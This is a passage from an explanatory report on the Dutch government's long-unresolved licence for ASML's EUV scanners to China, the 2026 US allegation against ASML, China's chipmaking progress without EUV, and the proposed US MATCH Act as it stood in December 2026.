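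Leaving the application open had advantages for the Dutch government. A formal refusal would have given China a decision to retaliate against and ASML one to challenge in court, and would have required the government to notify the other EU member states. Approval would have meant defying the United States. While the application was under review, ministers could truthfully say that they had not yet decided.

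ASML had little reason to press for a decision. Dutch administrative law generally lets an applicant go to court when the authorities miss a deadline, but ASML is not known to have tried. Wennink said in January 2020 that the long wait surprised him but would have "zero impact" on the company's finances. If ASML could not ship to one country, he said, it would ship to "country 'B, C, or D' instead". The company had sold 26 EUV scanners in 2019 for €2.8 billion and expected to ship 35 in 2020.

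## Has the withholding held since 2019, and what has it achieved?

ASML has never shipped an EUV scanner to China, and nothing public suggests that any Dutch government has granted a licence for one since 2019. Chinese chipmakers have made fairly advanced chips without EUV, but at higher cost and with more faulty chips than foreign rivals. The American campaign has since moved on to immersion DUV scanners. In 2026 members of Congress proposed overriding the Dutch government, which earlier US administrations had tried to persuade.

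### Dutch policy after 2020

The absence of EUV scanner shipments to China suggests that ASML has not received the new licence it has been waiting for since June 2019, since it would be unlikely to leave that licence unused. This is not proof, because ASML never used its 2018 licence.

American pressure continued after the first Trump administration. The Wall Street Journal reported in July 2021 that Joe Biden's national security adviser, Jake Sullivan, had raised EUV sales with his Dutch counterpart within a month of Biden's inauguration. American officials later asked for limits on immersion DUV scanners too, and the Dutch government introduced them in 2023 and 2024. In January 2025 Dick Schoof, Rutte's successor as prime minister, said the Biden administration had "pushed very hard" and that he expected the same from the second Trump administration. Bloomberg's *Trump to Push Hard on ASML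 Export Controls, Dutch Premier Says* (2025) also quotes him as saying the two countries "are aligned" on China.

The current prime minister, Rob Jetten, has openly opposed American plans to restrict ASML further. His cabinet's objections concern DUV scanners, and it has not publicly argued for selling EUV scanners to China. The government left the export licence application undecided in 2019, and withholding the licence has in effect become standing policy under three prime ministers.

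The policy has cost ASML little, which may help explain why it lasted. The company earned €27 billion in China over three years, between 26% and 36% of its revenue, without selling any EUV scanners there, according to NL Times' *Dutch government irritated by U.S. plans for new ASML export restrictions* (2026).

### The allegation of June 2026

In June 2026 US commerce secretary Howard Lutnick told senior ASML executives that the US government believed an EUV scanner could be operating in China. Bloomberg first reported this, citing people familiar with the talks. ASML replied that it had not shipped China an EUV scanner or any component, module or equipment specially designed for one.

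*ASML denies US accusation an advanced machine reached China* (Gore-Langton, 2026) reports that senior officials, speaking anonymously, accused ASML of acting in bad faith and exporting EUV-related equipment. They declined to provide evidence, saying the information was too sensitive. The Commerce Department did not answer Bloomberg's repeated questions, including whether it had proof.

A hidden scanner is unlikely for practical reasons. The machine is about the size of a school bus and weighs about 180 tonnes. ASML ships it in large cargo planes, and it then needs extensive installation and calibration (Liu, 2026, *How the ASML China EUV saga points to tougher reality*). ASML builds only a few dozen a year for a handful of chipmakers, so a hidden one would be missing from a known factory.

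Running the scanner would be even harder than moving it. Tin from the light source gradually dirties the mirror that collects the light, and other parts wear out, so the owner needs a steady supply of spare parts and help from ASML's engineers. ASML has an interest in making this argument, but the facts behind it are well known in the industry.

The argument is weaker for components, because ASML can vouch for its own shipments but not for what resellers do with parts from used machines. Reuters had reported in December 2025 that Chinese engineers were building an EUV machine, using some parts from older ASML machines. American officials may have had that project in mind, but nobody has publicly connected it with Lutnick's claim.

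No evidence for the claim has emerged since. In November 2026, *Netherlands calls US bid to curb ASML exports unacceptable* (Stanciuc, 2026) still reported ASML's account as fact.

### What China makes without EUV

Chinese chipmakers have relied on multiple patterning, and resolution is not the main obstacle. Four perfectly interleaved exposures would reduce an immersion scanner's half-pitch from about 43 nm to about 11 nm, slightly finer than ASML's first commercial EUV scanners achieve in a single exposure.

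Every extra exposure can cause a defect, and even small error rates add up. Suppose a chip has 20 critical layers, and each exposure has a 99.5% chance of causing no fatal defect. About 90% of the chips would work with one exposure per layer, but only 67% with four. These numbers are invented, and real factories have many other sources of defects.

Chipmakers name each generation of their technology, or node, after a length such as 7 nm, although that length no longer matches the size of any particular part of the chip. TSMC made its first 7 nm chips in 2018 without EUV, so this was known to be physically possible before SMIC did it. TechInsights, a Canadian firm that takes chips apart, identified a 7 nm SMIC chip in a bitcoin-mining machine in 2022 and another in a Huawei phone in 2023.

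In December 2025 TechInsights examined the processor of a newer Huawei phone. It found that SMIC's latest process, N+3, was denser than its 7 nm process but much less dense than the 5 nm processes of TSMC and Samsung. Those two companies had been mass-producing 5 nm chips since 2020, so SMIC was more than five years behind them on density. By the end of 2025 TSMC was starting on 2 nm chips.

SMIC does not publish yields, the share of chips that work, so the available figures come from outsiders:

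- **Yield:** The Financial Times reported in February 2025 that close to 40% of Huawei's newest AI chips worked, up from about 20% a year earlier.
- **Cost:** The same newspaper reported in February 2024 that SMIC charged 40% to 50% more than TSMC for production at 5 nm and 7 nm.
- **Volume:** Jeffrey Kessler, the US official in charge of export controls, told Congress in June 2025 that Huawei could make at most 200,000 AI chips that year.

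Kessler was defending the controls, and some industry estimates were several times higher. Huawei had also stockpiled chips that TSMC had made for an intermediary, so its output of finished products overstates what Chinese factories could make.

### How much of the gap comes from EUV?

SMIC reached 7 nm without an EUV scanner. The lack of one matters more at 5 nm, because every company that mass-produces chips at 5 nm or below uses EUV. SMIC's N+3 process falls short of 5 nm even with heavy use of multiple patterning.

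Low yields are harder to attribute to the lack of an EUV scanner. Without one, SMIC has had to use more exposures per layer, but it has also faced other restrictions. In December 2020 the United States put SMIC on a trade blacklist and made it very difficult to sell the company equipment needed only for chips at 10 nm and below. In October 2022 it restricted many more tools and the American staff who service them. The Dutch and Japanese governments added their own controls in 2023. A factory short of inspection tools and experienced service engineers would struggle with yield even if it had EUV.

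The number of AI chips China can make also depends on fast memory, which the United States restricted in December 2024. The American company Micron has made such memory without EUV, so the Dutch decision alone does not explain a Chinese shortage of it.

The one scanner that SMIC ordered in 2018 would not have closed the gap either. It would have let SMIC's engineers learn the technology, but high-volume production would have required many more scanners. Withholding the licence mattered mostly because it also ruled out the orders that would have followed.

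### China's own prototype

Reuters reported in December 2025 that a team in a high-security laboratory in Shenzhen had completed a prototype EUV machine early that year. The team included former ASML engineers, who had reverse-engineered the company's scanners. The prototype filled nearly an entire factory floor and could generate EUV light, but it had not yet produced a working chip.

According to Reuters, the Chinese government wanted the prototype to produce working chips by 2028, but people close to the project thought 2030 was more realistic. The team had particular trouble obtaining precise optics like those Zeiss makes for ASML. Even a machine that prints a working chip may be years away from running day and night in a factory, as ASML's long development showed.

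SMIC expected its ASML scanner to be running by mid-2020. Going by the dates in the Reuters report, the withholding will have kept EUV out of Chinese chip production for at least eight to ten years.

Critics argue that such controls also make China develop its own machines sooner. According to Stanciuc, ASML's finance chief, Roger Dassen, said in October 2026 that limiting sales would only push Chinese rivals to build their tools faster. Dassen has a commercial interest, but some evidence supports the claim. Reuters described the prototype as the result of a six-year government programme, which would have started in about 2019. In September 2025 the Financial Times reported that SMIC was testing an immersion DUV scanner from a Shanghai company, Yuliangsheng.

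China wanted its own EUV technology before the Dutch withheld the export licence. A research institute in Changchun had finished a state-funded EUV project by 2017. Selling scanners to SMIC would have given Chinese engineers complete machines to study. The withholding probably added money and urgency to an existing effort, but nobody can say by how many years it shortened the work.

Dassen's argument is more persuasive for DUV scanners. Chinese companies are much closer to a usable immersion scanner than to an EUV one, and a ban on ASML's machines would give those companies customers who can now buy better scanners from ASML. For EUV, the lead looks worth more than whatever the withholding did to speed up a rival that still has no product.

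### The MATCH Act

The argument over DUV scanners now centres on an American bill, the Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware (MATCH) Act. Its sponsors introduced it on 2 April 2026 with backing from both parties, as H.R. 8170 in the House and S. 4281 in the Senate, according to FDD Action's *Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware (MATCH) Act* (2026). Its lead Senate sponsors are Pete Ricketts, a Republican, and Andy Kim, a Democrat.

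In 2018 and 2019 American officials had to persuade the Dutch because ASML's scanner contained too little American content for US law to apply. The March 2026 draft of the U.S. House of Representatives' *MATCH Act* (2026) would remove that obstacle because it covers foreign-made equipment with any controlled American content. It also covers equipment containing chips presumably designed or made with American technology, and a modern scanner contains many chips.

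The draft gives "allied supplier" countries, such as the Netherlands and Japan, a chance to act first. These are the allies that make the listed equipment.

| Time after the bill becomes law | What the March 2026 draft requires |
|---|---|
| Immediately | American officials start talks with allied supplier countries |
| 60 days | They list the equipment and factories that the controls cover |
| 90 days | They brief Congress on the talks |
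| 150 days | They certify that all these allies have matching controls, or extend American controls to equipment from those that do not |
| Up to 240 days | Latest deadline, if they use a single waiver of up to 90 days |
| 5 years | The law expires |

To match the American controls, an ally would have to refuse licences for listed equipment throughout China and block almost all supplies and servicing for factories run by SMIC, Huawei and other named companies. The draft exempts existing factories in China owned by companies from outside the countries of concern. If an ally later adopted matching controls, the United States could lift its own.

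The list would include every immersion DUV scanner "regardless of overlay or other performance characteristics". Under the EU and Dutch rules, whether an immersion scanner needs a licence depends on its overlay or model. "Servicing" in the draft covers remote help, software updates and training as well as repairs. The servicing provision could hurt Chinese factories quickly, because they already own many ASML scanners and need to keep them running.

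The bill would change the rules for EUV scanners more than it would change whether China gets them. The scanners would also be on the list, so the Dutch government would have to adopt a policy of refusing them to China. It would lose the discretion it used to grant the licence in 2018 and to leave the next application undecided.

The MATCH Act's sponsors give both security and commercial reasons for it in the Office of Senator Pete Ricketts' *Ricketts, Kim to Introduce MATCH Act* (2026). They argue that Chinese companies evade restrictions on named firms by buying through front companies, and that the equipment supports China's military modernisation. They also complain that foreign suppliers sell China tools and servicing that American companies may not sell. Ricketts said the current situation "puts American companies last".

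Dutch ministers object mainly to the compulsion in the US bill that would curb ASML's sales. Trade minister Sjoerd Sjoerdsma said in June 2026 that export control works best when countries cooperate "out of conviction". In November he told parliament that the Netherlands "will not be dictated to" and that ASML might be unable to do any business in China (Quell, 2026, *Trade minister hits out at US bill to curb ASML sales*). The lower house wrote to Congress that the bill would replace partnership with coercion (Nieuws.nl, 2026, *Tweede Kamer vraagt VS exportbeperkingen ASML te stoppen*).

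The EUV case partly supports Sjoerdsma, because the Dutch have withheld the scanner for seven years without any American law requiring it. The sponsors can reply that persuasion worked more slowly for DUV scanners. The Dutch DUV controls took effect almost a year after the American rules of October 2022, and ASML kept selling older immersion models to China in the meantime.

The MATCH Act would cost ASML far more than the loss of EUV sales did. IO+'s *ASML caught between US and China over MATCH Act* (2026) puts the threatened sales at up to $9 billion, roughly what ASML has earned in China in an average recent year. JP Morgan estimates a smaller loss, 10% of ASML's expected revenue for 2028, according to 葉's *美國會推 MATCH Act 擴大晶片設備禁令 歐盟艾司摩爾首當其衝* (2026).

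### Where the bill stood in early December 2026

By July 2026 lawmakers were moving to add the bill to the annual defence authorisation act, along with two bills on AI chips. Beijing denounced the plan as a threat to global supply chains (Chow, 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*). Congress has passed a defence act every year for more than half a century, so a measure attached to it is much more likely to become law than a bill on its own.

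Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, endorsed the chip measures on 3 December, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026). Faisal (2026) reports in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* that Scott was the last lawmaker whose approval the plan needed. Faisal also reports that negotiators had softened the servicing rules, so that ASML would need American permission to service restricted machines in China but would not face an outright ban.

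The next day Jetten called the bill "extremely unwise and also unnecessary" and announced that his cabinet would write to Congress as well, according to Nieuws.nl's *Kabinet waarschuwt VS voor beperkingen ASML* (2026). In September he had still been confident of finding a solution with the American government. 葉 reports that, according to a senior European official, the White House answered EU complaints by calling the bill an initiative of Congress.

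As of 5 December the bill was not law. Congress planned a final vote on the defence act before its year-end recess, and Trump would then have to sign it. Lawmakers could also drop the chip measures at the last moment, as they did in 2025 with a similar measure that Nvidia and the White House opposed. If the MATCH Act becomes law at the end of December with its deadlines unchanged, the Dutch government will have until late May 2027 to align its controls, or until late August if Washington grants the waiver.
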